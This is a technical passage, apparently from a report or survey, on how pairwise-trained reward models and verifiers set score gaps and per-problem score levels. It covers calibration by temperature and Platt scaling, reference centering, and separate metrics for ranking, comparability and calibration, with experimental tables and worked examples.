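A step on w widens a pair's gap in proportion to the squared distance between its two answers, so doubling the distance widens the gap four times as much. If the labels are noisy and a flexible verifier reaches the minimum of the loss, the distance affects only how fast it gets there. Separable data has no such minimum, so the distance also affects how large the gap is when training stops. If every gap could move independently, a pair with twice the distance would end a long training run with a gap larger by about 1.4,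 even though both pairs had equally certain labels.

To correct the imbalance, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the pair's distance relative to a running average. They tested this with two small language models and two data sets. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy over all four categories by 1.2 to 1.7. On one data set they also tried a margin inside the loss and label smoothing, and each lowered average accuracy for both models. They measured ranking accuracy but did not test whether their correction brings gaps closer to true log-odds.

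### Pairwise calibration and temperature

Training alone does not guarantee that gaps are log-odds, so a developer has to check them on new pairs. A verifier has pairwise calibration if σ(d) matches how often the first answer wins. For example, among pairs for which σ(d) is 0.8, the first answer should win about 80 percent of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups pairs by predicted probability and averages, across groups, the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed win rate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts every pair in both orders with opposite labels so that the result does not depend on which answer is listed first.

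Temperature scaling corrects gaps that are all too large or too small by the same factor. It replaces σ(d) with σ(d / T), where the temperature T is a positive number fitted on labelled pairs that the verifier did not train on. If answers that lead by 3 win only 73 percent of the time, a temperature of 3 lowers the predicted probability from 95 percent to 73 percent. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each verifier on 11,026 pairs and evaluates the probabilities on 11,535 pairs from different problems.

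A related method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, and predicts the probability that the first answer is better as σ(a × d + b), where d is the gap. If the two answers are in arbitrary order, b should be zero, because swapping them must change the probability from p to 1 − p. *WildReward* (2026) fitted the two numbers on half the pairs in a reward-model benchmark, and on the other half, confidence differed from accuracy by less than 3 percent on average. A simple correction can therefore make a verifier's gaps usable as confidence estimates. This result may not carry over to verifiers trained on pairs, because the *WildReward* verifier learned from ordered ratings.

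A single temperature can make a verifier's predictions correct on average while leaving large errors on each kind of problem. Suppose the gap between the two scores is 2 for every pair in a test set that is half mathematics and half writing. The higher-scoring answer wins 73 percent of the mathematics pairs and 88 percent of the writing pairs. The best temperature is about 1.4, which gives a prediction of 80.5 percent for every pair. This matches the overall win rate, so the measured calibration error is zero, but the prediction is 7.5 percentage points too high on mathematics and 7.5 points too low on writing.

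Separate temperatures for mathematics and writing would fix this example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* likewise notes that a single global fit can't accurately convert scores to probabilities of quality when the relationship between them changes from prompt to prompt. Its remedy is to use separate calibration data for different kinds of prompt, which requires more labels. The guide adds that reinforcement learning shifts the distribution of scores as the language model improves, so a correction fitted to an earlier version may no longer hold.

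*InfAlign* (2024) gives some evidence that the spread of scores varies by problem. It scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences, then plotted each score against the response's rank for its prompt. The relationship differed between prompts, so the same score gap could separate many responses on one prompt and few on another. The paper calls this miscalibration, but it measures calibration against ranks rather than preference probabilities. Responses to some prompts may be closer in quality than responses to others, and then correct log-odds would produce the same pattern.

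Temperature scaling does not improve comparisons across problems. If a score contains an offset c(x), dividing by T leaves an offset of c(x) / T. Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, even across problems, so pooled selection keeps the same candidates. The second verifier in the earlier example had perfect gaps, so its best temperature is 1, but it still scores the hard problem's best candidate at 0.81 and the easy problem's best at 0.75. At a temperature of 2 these would become 0.41 and 0.38, in the same wrong order.

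### Using votes instead of gaps

Halpern and colleagues define "pairwise calibration" as a property of an ensemble of verifiers. Each verifier votes for the answer it scores higher, and the votes have weights αⱼ that sum to 1. For a pair of answers, let p̂ be the total weight of the verifiers that vote for the first answer and p* the true share of people who prefer it. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over problems and pairs is at most ε. The definition uses only the sign of each verifier's score gap, so offsetting or rescaling a verifier's scores doesn't affect it.

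A fairly small ensemble can meet the condition. If we draw k people at random and give each a verifier that reproduces their preferences, the share of votes for an answer has a variance of p*(1 − p*) / k, which is at most 1 / (4k). Some ensemble of 25 verifiers therefore has a squared error no greater than 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard even with one problem and known preference shares, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP.

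In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one verifier at a time. They train the first to match the observed vote shares, using squared error and σ(d) as a smooth substitute for a vote. They train each later verifier on the residual, the difference between the observed share and the current ensemble's prediction, and refit all the weights after each addition. They trained eight verifiers this way on each of four data sets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three data sets contain votes by people, and the fourth uses ten reward models as voters.

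A single verifier that casts one whole vote can predict only that 0 or 100 percent of people prefer an answer. If 75 percent prefer it, the verifier's squared error is at least 0.0625. On problems held out from training, ensembles of two to four verifiers had lower errors than the best possible single verifier of this kind, and the gains tapered off at around six verifiers. The ensemble's members also ranked answers differently from one another, so they were not eight copies of one verifier.

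But the limit applies only to whole votes. A single verifier with a gap of 1.10 predicts 75 percent through σ(d) and has no error on that pair. The experiment therefore shows that several votes represent disagreement better than one vote, but not whether they represent it better than one well-fitted gap. Votes do have an advantage when preferences form a cycle. In the example with A, B and C, three verifiers, one for each labeler, reproduce all three two-thirds majorities exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

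Few data sets have enough votes per pair to check either method precisely. The human-labelled sets in the experiment average between 3.5 and 7.6 votes per pair. With four voters and a true share of 75 percent, the observed share has an expected squared error of 0.047 from chance, so even an ensemble that predicted the true share exactly would appear to have that much error.

### Two verifiers, two units

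A gap of 2 on one verifier may not represent the same confidence as a gap of 2 on another. If both verifiers met the conditions for log-odds, their gaps would be in the same unit. In practice, training time, penalties and changes to the loss all affect the size of gaps, so each verifier has its own unit.

In a study of social bias, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored sentences about 60 occupations that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female, then calculated the average score gap for each occupation. The table shows the average size of those gaps, ignoring their direction, beside each model's accuracy at preferring safe responses to unsafe ones in a separate test.

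| Reward model | Average size of the pronoun gap | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 26.975 | 84.0% |
| Skywork-8B | 1.253 | 92.2% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.293 | 88.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.072 | 87.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.002 | 84.8% |

The largest gap is more than 13,000 times the smallest, while the accuracies differ by at most about 8 percentage points. Without ArmoRM, which is not a clean comparison because it combines predicted absolute ratings for 19 qualities, the largest gap is still about 375 times the smallest. Scale clearly accounts for much of the spread, though some of it could reflect real differences in bias. Eurus's average gap is more than 20 times Skywork's, yet its preference is less consistent. Eurus scored the female version higher in 65 percent of pairs, while Skywork scored the male version higher in 73 percent.

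If gaps were log-odds, a gap of 27 would mean odds of about 500 billion to one, which is absurd for a change of pronoun. Eurus was trained with a modified objective intended to improve its judgment of reasoning, so there was little reason to expect its gaps to be log-odds. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also report that scoring identical text with a different batch size changed between 2 and 20 percent of the pronoun decisions, with Eurus among the most affected models. A gap of 27 would be enormous on Skywork's scale, but Eurus's pronoun gaps were about as large as this numerical noise.

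Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat a reward model's scale as arbitrary, meaning that its scores can be multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant. They therefore compare models only by measures that depend on the sign of a gap. These changes do preserve rankings, but doubling every gap changes the Bradley-Terry loss, and can increase it when labels are noisy. The scale is therefore arbitrary only to the extent that the data and training fail to determine it.

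Fitting a temperature for each verifier on the same labelled pairs puts their gaps in a common unit. If one verifier needs a temperature of 20 and another needs 0.5, a raw gap of 2 means a 52 percent chance that the higher-scored answer is better on the first and a 98 percent chance on the second. Without this step, the verifier with the higher temperature would dominate an average of their scores, whether or not it was more accurate. Even after this step, the gaps are comparable only on average, since each temperature may be wrong for a particular kind of problem.

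Pairwise training reliably determines which answer in a training pair scores higher, to the extent that the labels are right and the network can tell the answers apart. It determines the size of the gap between the two scores only under the conditions for reading that gap as log-odds. A temperature fitted afterwards corrects the size of the gaps on average over the pairs used to fit it. Neither the training nor the temperature determines the overall level of a problem's scores.

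## Where a trained model's score levels come from and what they tell

Because offsets cancel in the pairwise loss, the loss does not determine each problem's score level. But a trained verifier is a single network that uses the same weights to score a geometry solution and a cooking recipe. Once training ends, those weights give every problem a definite level. A network that has learned what good answers look like might score all of a problem's candidates highly when all of them are good, which would make the levels useful.

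### What shared weights do to the levels

Take again a verifier that computes its score as w·h + b, where h is a vector representing the problem and the candidate together, and suppose for now that only w and b change in training. A training step on one pair adds a multiple of h₊ − h₋ to w. The same step changes the score of every other candidate, whichever problem it answers, by

η × (1 − σ(d)) × h·(h₊ − h₋),

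where η is the learning rate, d is the pair's gap and h represents the other candidate. Its score rises if its representation points in the direction that separates the winner from the loser. If complete answers usually beat incomplete ones, w gains weight on completeness, and a problem whose candidates are all complete gets a high level. No pair ever compared those candidates with answers to another problem.

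The transfer works only when a feature is related to quality in the same way across problems as within them. Suppose longer answers usually win their pairs because they cover more of the question. Answers to problems that call for length then get high score levels, even when they are poor.

Features of the problem alone, such as its subject, cancel in h₊ − h₋, so the pairs give no gradient to their weights or to the constant b. These weights keep their initial values, which are usually random, unless weight decay (a routine shrinking of all weights) moves them towards zero. In a real network, training also changes h, which mixes features of the problem and the answer, so the two kinds of feature don't separate this cleanly.

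The problem's text partly predicts the score level in released models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. A linear model given an embedding of the problem's text predicted between 7 and 31 percent of the variation in average score across problems it had not seen. Problem length and the number of conversation turns together explained between 1 and 24 percent.

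Length also affected scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 single-turn problems at the median length. All 17 models they tested gave lower average scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves hardly differed. Part of the drop came from the responses, because large differences remained even when the same generic instruction replaced every problem.

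### A penalty that centres scores on zero

Some training recipes add a loss term that acts directly on the level of the scores. Montgomery and colleagues add a penalty on squared scores to the pairwise loss. This pulls each problem's average score towards zero, which has an odd effect on problems of different difficulty.

Suppose correct candidates outscore incorrect ones by 4 on every problem, and the scores for each problem average zero. On an easy problem, where nine of ten candidates are correct, the correct ones score 0.4 and the incorrect one scores −3.6. On a hard problem, where only one of ten is correct, the correct one scores 3.6 and the others score −0.4. A correct answer to the hard problem therefore scores 3.2 higher than a correct answer to the easy one. A threshold of zero would still separate right from wrong here, but a filter that keeps the top few percent would keep mostly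 answers to hard problems.

The network can reach these levels only if it can estimate from the text how often candidates for a problem are correct, and a weak penalty may not train it to do that. Montgomery and colleagues dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so neither the penalty nor the pairwise loss acted on them, and nothing in training directly trained the verifier to give all-correct problems different levels from all-incorrect ones.

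### Levels set by the normalisation of probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fixes the level of each problem's scores by making the average of e^(s/β) over the starting model's answers equal 1, where s is an answer's score. Hosseini and colleagues trained their verifier this way, so its score is s = β log(V(y | x) / G(y | x)), where V(y | x) and G(y | x) are the probabilities of answer y to problem x under the verifier and the starting model.

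To see what this does to the level, suppose the starting model solves a problem with probability p, and the verifier gives the score u to every correct answer and v to every incorrect one. Then

p e^(u/β) + (1 − p) e^(v/β) = 1.

Once training has set the gap u − v, this equation determines both scores. The table uses β = 1 and a gap of 2.

| Chance that the starting model is correct | Score of a correct answer | Score of an incorrect answer |
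|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.51 | −0.49 |
| 50% | 0.57 | −1.43 |
| 90% | 0.09 | −1.91 |

Correct answers score lower on easier problems because there is less probability left to give them. If correct answers already have 90 percent of the probability, the verifier can raise their total by a factor of at most 1.11, which caps their score at 0.11. If they have 10 percent, it can raise their total tenfold, which caps their score at 2.30. If the starting model always solves a problem, or never does, a verifier that treats all the model's answers alike has to give each of them a score of 0. The score level therefore reflects how much probability the verifier can move between answers.

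The rule covers every text the model could write, so it only loosely constrains the few candidates sampled. Training can lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair while widening the gap between them. The lost probability goes to texts outside the data, so the scores of all the sampled candidates can fall together.

To select answers, Hosseini and colleagues rank candidates by V(y | x) instead of by the ratio. This adds log G(y | x), the log-probability of the answer under the starting model, to s/β. The level of log V then depends on how many ways there are to write an answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 texts gives each a log-probability of −6.9, and one that spreads it over a million gives each −13.8, whether or not any of them is correct. This doesn't harm best-of-64 selection, which Hosseini and colleagues used, but a single threshold on log V across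 problems would mostly separate answers by their length and by how many ways there are to write them.

### The same answer under two prompts

Changing one demographic word in a prompt while keeping the answer fixed is a clean test of how a problem's text shifts scores. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is described as black or white, or as female or male. For this test they used the 1,737 pairs where the demographic word should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

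A small language model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on pairs, scored each response under both versions of the prompt. Demir and colleagues kept only responses without any demographic word that would need swapping, so the answer was the same under both versions. A positive difference in the table means a higher score under the white or male prompt.

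| Word changed | Average difference | Comparisons won by the white or male prompt | Difference for responses written to the white or male prompt | Difference for responses written to the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Female or male | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

Demir and colleagues split each difference into two parts. The first is the average of the last two columns, a shift of about 0.24 in favour of white and male prompts, whichever prompt the response was written for. This shift is a problem offset. The second is half the difference between the columns, 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, which is a bonus a response gets when scored under the prompt it was written for. The bonus favours some responses to a prompt over others, so it can change the ranking within a problem.

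Reinforcement learning that compares responses only within one prompt cancels the constant shift but still rewards a language model for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender. Pooled selection cancels neither effect, so a filter using this reward model would tend to keep more answers from white and male prompts even when the answers are identical.

The test covers one reward model, and the shift was far from uniform. The average absolute difference was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender, about twice the net shift. Still, the test shows that a trained verifier's levels can respond to words that have no bearing on quality. It doesn't measure how much of the level is such noise, and most of the evidence on that comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

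### How much scores vary between problems

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divide the variance of a model's scores into a part that lies between problems and a part that lies among the candidates for one problem. The between-problem share is

variance of the levels / (variance of the levels + variance within problems).

It is 0 if all problems have the same level and close to 1 if candidates for the same problem get almost the same score. The estimate can be slightly negative when the true value is 0.

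On the validation part of HelpSteer2, which has two responses to each problem, the share was between 34 and 64 percent for the six reward models and −1 percent for human helpfulness ratings of the same responses. The raters saw almost no difference in average quality between problems, even though the models' average scores varied a great deal from problem to problem. On HelpSteer, the older set that supplied the pool of 378 problems with four responses each, the human share was 26 percent. Eighteen released models, including three general language models asked to rate helpfulness, had shares of 45 to 65 percent.

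These comparisons probably overstate the excess. A single annotator rated each HelpSteer response, and random errors in the ratings add variance within problems, which lowers the human share. Correcting for several plausible error rates raises that share to between 32 and 55 percent, and the upper end of that range overlaps with the models' shares. On HelpSteer2, raters scored a problem's two responses one after the other, so they may have rated them partly against each other, which would hide real differences between problems.

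A large share could come from useful information or from noise, so the levels need to be compared with human ratings. Across HelpSteer problems, a model's average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. But both averages come from the same four responses, so the correlation reflects the quality of those responses as well as anything lasting about the problem. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model's average from half of a problem's responses and the human average from the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human averages from the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models came fairly close to what the ratings allow. On HelpSteer2, the same split gave correlations within 0.08 of zero, as expected if the ratings contain no problem level to predict.

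A further test replaced every HelpSteer problem with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. Scores still clustered by original problem, with shares of 47 to 79 percent for the six models, because responses to the same problem share a subject and often a style. But the correlation between average scores and average human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Much of the clustering is therefore unrelated to helpfulness, and the part that is related appears only when the model can read the problem.

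Some of the variation comes from the training run. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on the same pairs with five random seeds, and its between-problem share on HelpSteer2 ranged from 34 to 56 percent. When they trained on ratings instead, the share still ranged from 29 to 46 percent. The ranges for the two losses did not overlap on HelpSteer, where the share was 42 to 48 percent for models trained on ratings and 60 to 76 percent for models trained on pairs.

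A developer cannot use the share to choose a model. Adding a suitable offset to each problem's scores can give the share any value from 0 to almost 1 without changing any ranking within a problem. Applying the same increasing function to all scores can also change the share, without changing any pooled selection. The direct test is to remove the levels and see whether selection gets better or worse.

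### What happens when the levels are removed

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the levels by reference centering. For each problem, they sampled separate reference responses from two small language models, averaged the reward model's scores for them, and subtracted that average from every candidate's score. If a candidate scores 6 and the problem's references average 5, the centered score is 1. Subtracting the same average from all of a problem's candidates cannot change their ranking.

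Centering made pooled selection worse for all six models on the HelpSteer pool. If the levels were only noise, it should have improved selection or left it about the same. The table shows the results for keeping the top 30 percent, or 454 responses, with twelve references per problem. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and random selection gives an average of 2.83.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating selected with raw scores | Change after centering | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of responses removed | Average rating of responses added |
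|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

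The change equals the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the last two columns. In the top row, centering replaced half of the selected responses with ones rated 0.66 points lower on average, which lowered the selection's mean rating by 0.33 points. Centering took between 29 and 102 of the 454 places from the third of problems with the best-rated candidates, while the third with the worst-rated candidates gained between 28 and 91. It made the selection worse at every cut-off from 10 to 70 percent.

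The three models trained on pairs lost 0.25 points on average, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.11. The levels of the pairwise models therefore carried useful information, even though the training loss does not determine them. The larger drop doesn't show that their levels were better than those of the other models, because the pairwise models selected slightly worse responses to begin with. The comparison is also uneven, since ArmoRM and DPA were trained on HelpSteer data, according to their developers. Demir and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which lost the most, favours white and male prompts. A model's levels can contain both useful information and an irrelevant bias, and centering removes both.

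The score levels also mattered more here than the rankings. If we kept each model's ranking within every problem but used the human ratings to choose how many responses to take from each, the average rating of the selected set would be 0.36 to 0.48 points higher than with raw scores. Correcting all the rankings as well would add at most another 0.055 points. Both figures exaggerate what a real scorer could gain, because they count ratings that are too high by chance as quality, but the difference between them is large.

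Centering also subtracts more than an arbitrary offset. The average score of the references reflects how well two small models answered the problem, and their responses were two to three times as long as the candidates. A candidate can therefore gain simply because the small models did badly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several alternatives:

- Centering on the scores of a problem's other three candidates lowered the average rating by 0.14 to 0.21 points.
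- References from a third language model did less damage than references from either of the original two, but all six averages still fell.
- Subtracting only a fraction of the reference average, with the fraction chosen on half of the problems, led to a best fraction of zero in every case except one, where it was a tenth.
- A fitted formula that weighted the reference average and the centred score separately changed the average rating by between −0.011 and +0.018, which is no clear improvement on raw scores.

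The damage extended beyond ordinary reward models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which rated each response ten times on a helpfulness scale, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. The WildReward verifier, which is trained to give scores comparable across problems, lost 0.17. Selecting with its raw scores gave an average of 3.24, no better than the others.

### Other data and an exception

Two further pools differ in the task and the definition of quality. RoSE contains summaries of news articles, and quality is the share of key facts that a summary includes. With 500 articles and eight summaries each, centering lowered this share for five of the six models, by up to 0.052, though one of the five drops was too small to distinguish from zero. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, the change was +0.003, with an interval from −0.007 to +0.015, so its levels on this task were apparently neither useful nor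 harmful.

On IFEval, where a program checks whether each response follows its instructions, centering lowered the pass rate of the selected set by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. Levels can help a lot there because the six candidates all pass or all fail on about half of the problems. But the pools differ in domain, source of responses and quality measure, so the results cannot show why ArmoRM's levels help on one pool and not on another.

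In HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differ between problems. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred each response's score using the other response to the same problem, the correlation between scores and ratings across the whole set rose slightly for four of the six models and fell for two. On HelpSteer, the same kind of centring lowered the correlation for all six, for example from 0.54 to 0.40 for ArmoRM. Score levels thus help predict ratings when average quality differs between problems, and can make the predictions worse when it does not. Even on HelpSteer2, though, the top 30 percent of responses by centred score were rated 0.01 to 0.24 points lower than the top 30 percent by raw score.

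For five of the six models, a raw-score threshold set to accept 30 percent of responses on one half of HelpSteer accepted 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. The accepted responses on HelpSteer2 had average ratings between 3.19 and 3.37, close to the averages on HelpSteer, so much of the increase may reflect better responses or more generous raters. But the share of accepted responses rated below 2 also rose for these five models, from 0.4–2.6 percent on the half used to set the threshold to 3.4–8.5 percent on HelpSteer2.

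### Training with correct, shuffled and missing levels

Released models differ in data, architecture and size as well as in their loss. To isolate the level, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models that differ only in what the loss tells them about it. They started from the squared error between scores and ratings, with its separate terms for the spread of a problem's errors and for its level. All three versions keep the spread term:

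- The correct-mean version also trains each problem's average score towards that problem's average rating.
- The permuted-mean version trains it towards the average rating of another problem, chosen at random.
- The omitted-mean version drops the term, so that any offset has the same loss.

In the permuted-mean version, the loss pushes all problems towards the same score level, which it doesn't do in the omitted-mean version. A shuffled average has nothing to do with the problem it is assigned to, so the best prediction for every problem is the overall average.

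In the main comparison, each version of the model was trained on 5,239 HelpSteer problems with four rated responses each and tested on 1,123 others. Each version was run with five seeds. Ranking accuracy is the share of differently rated response pairs that the model orders correctly.

| Model size | Version | Ranking accuracy within problems | Average rating of the top 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
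| 1.7 billion | Correct mean | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted mean | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted mean | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct mean | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted mean | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted mean | 0.742 | 3.202 |

A randomly selected set is rated 2.850. At 1.7 billion parameters, the omitted-mean model ranked answers within problems most accurately, but the set it selected was rated 0.118 points lower than the correct-mean model's (interval 0.072 to 0.160). The same happened at 0.6 billion parameters, where the difference was 0.095 points. The correct-mean model selected the better set in all five seeds at both sizes. A developer who chose among these models by ranking accuracy would have picked a worse one for filtering data.

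Choosing among released models by ranking accuracy reduced performance less. Across nine of them, choosing a model by the quality of its selections instead gained 0.04 points on held-out problems. The gain disappeared when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the 57 problems whose four responses all had the same rating. Those problems don't affect ranking accuracy, but their responses are still candidates in a pooled selection.

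The Bradley-Terry and rating-trained models compared earlier came from a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, where the rating-trained model is the correct-mean version. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry model's selection from the 378-problem pool was rated 0.180 points lower than the rating-trained model's (interval 0.124 to 0.244). The experiment's other versions help explain this difference.

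| Version, 1.7 billion parameters | Ranking accuracy within problems | Average rating of the top 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mean | 0.681 | 3.222 |
| Omitted mean | 0.650 | 3.162 |
| Permuted mean | 0.664 | 3.144 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin from the ratings | 0.668 | 3.072 |
| Squared error on win or loss | 0.629 | 3.054 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.668 | 3.042 |

The missing level target accounts for only part of the Bradley-Terry model's deficit. Neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the omitted-mean loss constrains the levels, but the omitted-mean model selected a set rated 0.12 points higher despite ranking slightly worse within problems, so its levels were evidently more useful. This may be because the omitted-mean loss fits finite rating differences, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as score gaps widen. But the two models also trained with different settings, so the experiment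 can't isolate the cause.

The pointwise model trained on win or loss was hardly better at selecting responses than the Bradley-Terry model. Its training labels are 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, so the labels for every pair average one half, however good the two responses are. The model scores each response separately but learns nothing about the pair's level. Ratings helped because they record when both responses are good or both are bad.

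This also makes the correct-mean version's results harder to interpret. An average rating of 4 gives the network information about the problem, but also indicates that these particular responses are good, which the network can use to learn to judge responses to any problem. On the HelpSteer2 pairs, adding the correct mean raised ranking accuracy from 0.650 to 0.681, so its advantage in selection there may come partly from better judgments of individual responses. Better ranking cannot explain the advantage in the main HelpSteer comparison, where ranking accuracy fell.

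Applying reference centering to these small models gives the most direct evidence that undetermined levels can be informative. The omitted-mean model had learned only from differences between responses to the same problem, but removing its levels lowered the average rating of its selection by 0.16 points. The average fell by 0.14 for the correct-mean model and by only 0.07 for the permuted-mean model, which training had pushed towards equal levels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had lost the original weights of the omitted-mean and permuted-mean models, so they retrained both for this test. The retrained models agreed with the originals on only 81 to 85 percent of pairwise rankings, but the order of the three models when selecting with raw scores stayed the same.

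Better selection has not yet produced a measurably better language model in these experiments. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered one pool of preference data by raw scores and by centred scores, and the resulting sets overlapped by only 30 percent. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set, and both trained models won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the original model. The language models judging these comparisons often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the test is too weak to show that the filters are equally good.

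The proof shows that the loss leaves score levels undetermined for every verifier trained only on pairs within problems, but those levels can still be informative. They improved selection for the released pairwise models on HelpSteer and IFEval, even though one of those models also shifts its scores with a person's race or gender. Whether another verifier's levels help depends on which features its network carried over from one problem to the next, and on whether quality differs between the problems in the pool. The training loss doesn't measure either, so a developer needs quality labels that span several problems to find out.

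## Measuring ranking, calibration and comparability separately

A developer who has correctness labels for candidate answers to many problems can test a verifier's ranking, comparability and calibration separately. Each needs its own test, because a verifier can be perfect at one and no better than chance at another.

### Ranking within a problem

Pair accuracy measures how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect answer to the same problem. AUROC within a problem is pair accuracy over all of that problem's correct-incorrect pairs, with ties counted as half. Averaging AUROC over problems weights every problem equally, while pooling all the pairs would give more weight to problems with a more even split between correct and incorrect answers.

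Within-problem AUROC compares pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so its average leaves out problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect. With Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's six candidates per problem, it would leave out about half of IFEval's problems. Reports of within-problem AUROC should also state how many problems were left out.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good best-of-N result, because AUROC counts every pair of correct and incorrect candidates, while best-of-N depends only on the top candidate. Suppose four of eight candidates are correct. If the verifier ranks an incorrect candidate first, then the four correct ones, then the other three incorrect ones, AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75, but best-of-8 returns a wrong answer. If it ranks a correct candidate first, then the four incorrect ones, then the other three correct ones, AUROC is 0.25, but best-of-8 returns a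 right answer. A developer who plans to use best-of-N should therefore measure its accuracy directly and compare it with the accuracy of a random choice.

### Comparability across problems

Pooled AUROC compares every correct candidate in the pool with every incorrect one, whichever problems they answer. Suppose the correct and incorrect candidates score 5 and 4 on one problem, and 1 and 0 on another. Within-problem AUROC is 1 for both. The verifier misranks one of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate in the pool, because the correct candidate scoring 1 is ranked below the incorrect one scoring 4. Pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75.

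Even 0.75 overstates how well the verifier compares answers across problems, because two of the four pairs lie within a problem. On the two pairs that cross problems, the verifier is right once, which is what a coin toss would average. Keeping the top two candidates yields one correct answer, the same as the average for a random selection.

In a pool of realistic size, AUROC almost entirely measures comparisons across problems, because very few pairs come from the same problem. With 500 problems and eight candidates each, four of them correct, there are 4 million pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate, and only 8,000 of them (0.2 percent) are within a problem.

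If the verifier will filter a pool, for example by keeping the top 10 percent of candidates, the developer should also measure the share of kept candidates that are correct. Pooled AUROC gives pairs far below the cut-off the same weight as other pairs, even though misordering them doesn't change which candidates the filter keeps.

### Calibration

Testing calibration requires a predicted probability for each candidate, such as σ(s). A reliability curve groups candidates by that prediction and plots the share that are correct in each group against the group's average prediction. For a calibrated verifier, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the curve:

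calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in group b − average prediction in group b|,

where n_b is the number of candidates in group b and n is the total. Unlike pairwise calibration, this measure is affected by problem offsets.

Errors on easy and hard problems can cancel when both fall into one group, so the developer should repeat the test on problems of similar difficulty. Estimating difficulty from the candidates used in the test would distort the result. Suppose every candidate has a 50 percent chance of being correct, and the verifier rightly predicts 0.5 each time. With four independent candidates per problem, one problem in 16 has no correct candidate by chance. Grouping those problems as "hard" would make the prediction look 50 percentage points too high. The developer can avoid this by estimating difficulty from a separate sample of candidates for each problem.

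### Scores that pass one test and fail another

Suppose an easy problem has ten candidate answers, nine of them correct, and a hard problem has ten, one of them correct. A verifier scores every candidate for the easy problem 1 and every candidate for the hard problem 0. Across both problems, there are 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. The correct candidate scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one, so pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each problem, all the scores tie, so within-problem AUROC is 0.5.

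The table compares four verifiers on these 20 candidates. The first ranks the candidates in the same order as the verifier just described, but its scores of 0.9 and 0.1 match the share of correct candidates. The calibration error groups candidates by exact score, and the version by difficulty averages the two problems' errors.

| Scores | Within-problem AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error by difficulty | Expected correct answers from best-of-10, out of 2 | Expected correct answers in the top ten of the pool |
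|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the easy problem, 0.1 on the hard one | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 for every candidate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Easy: 0.4 if correct, 0.3 if not. Hard: 0.9 if correct, 0.8 if not | 1 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 if correct, 0.1 if not | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 10 |

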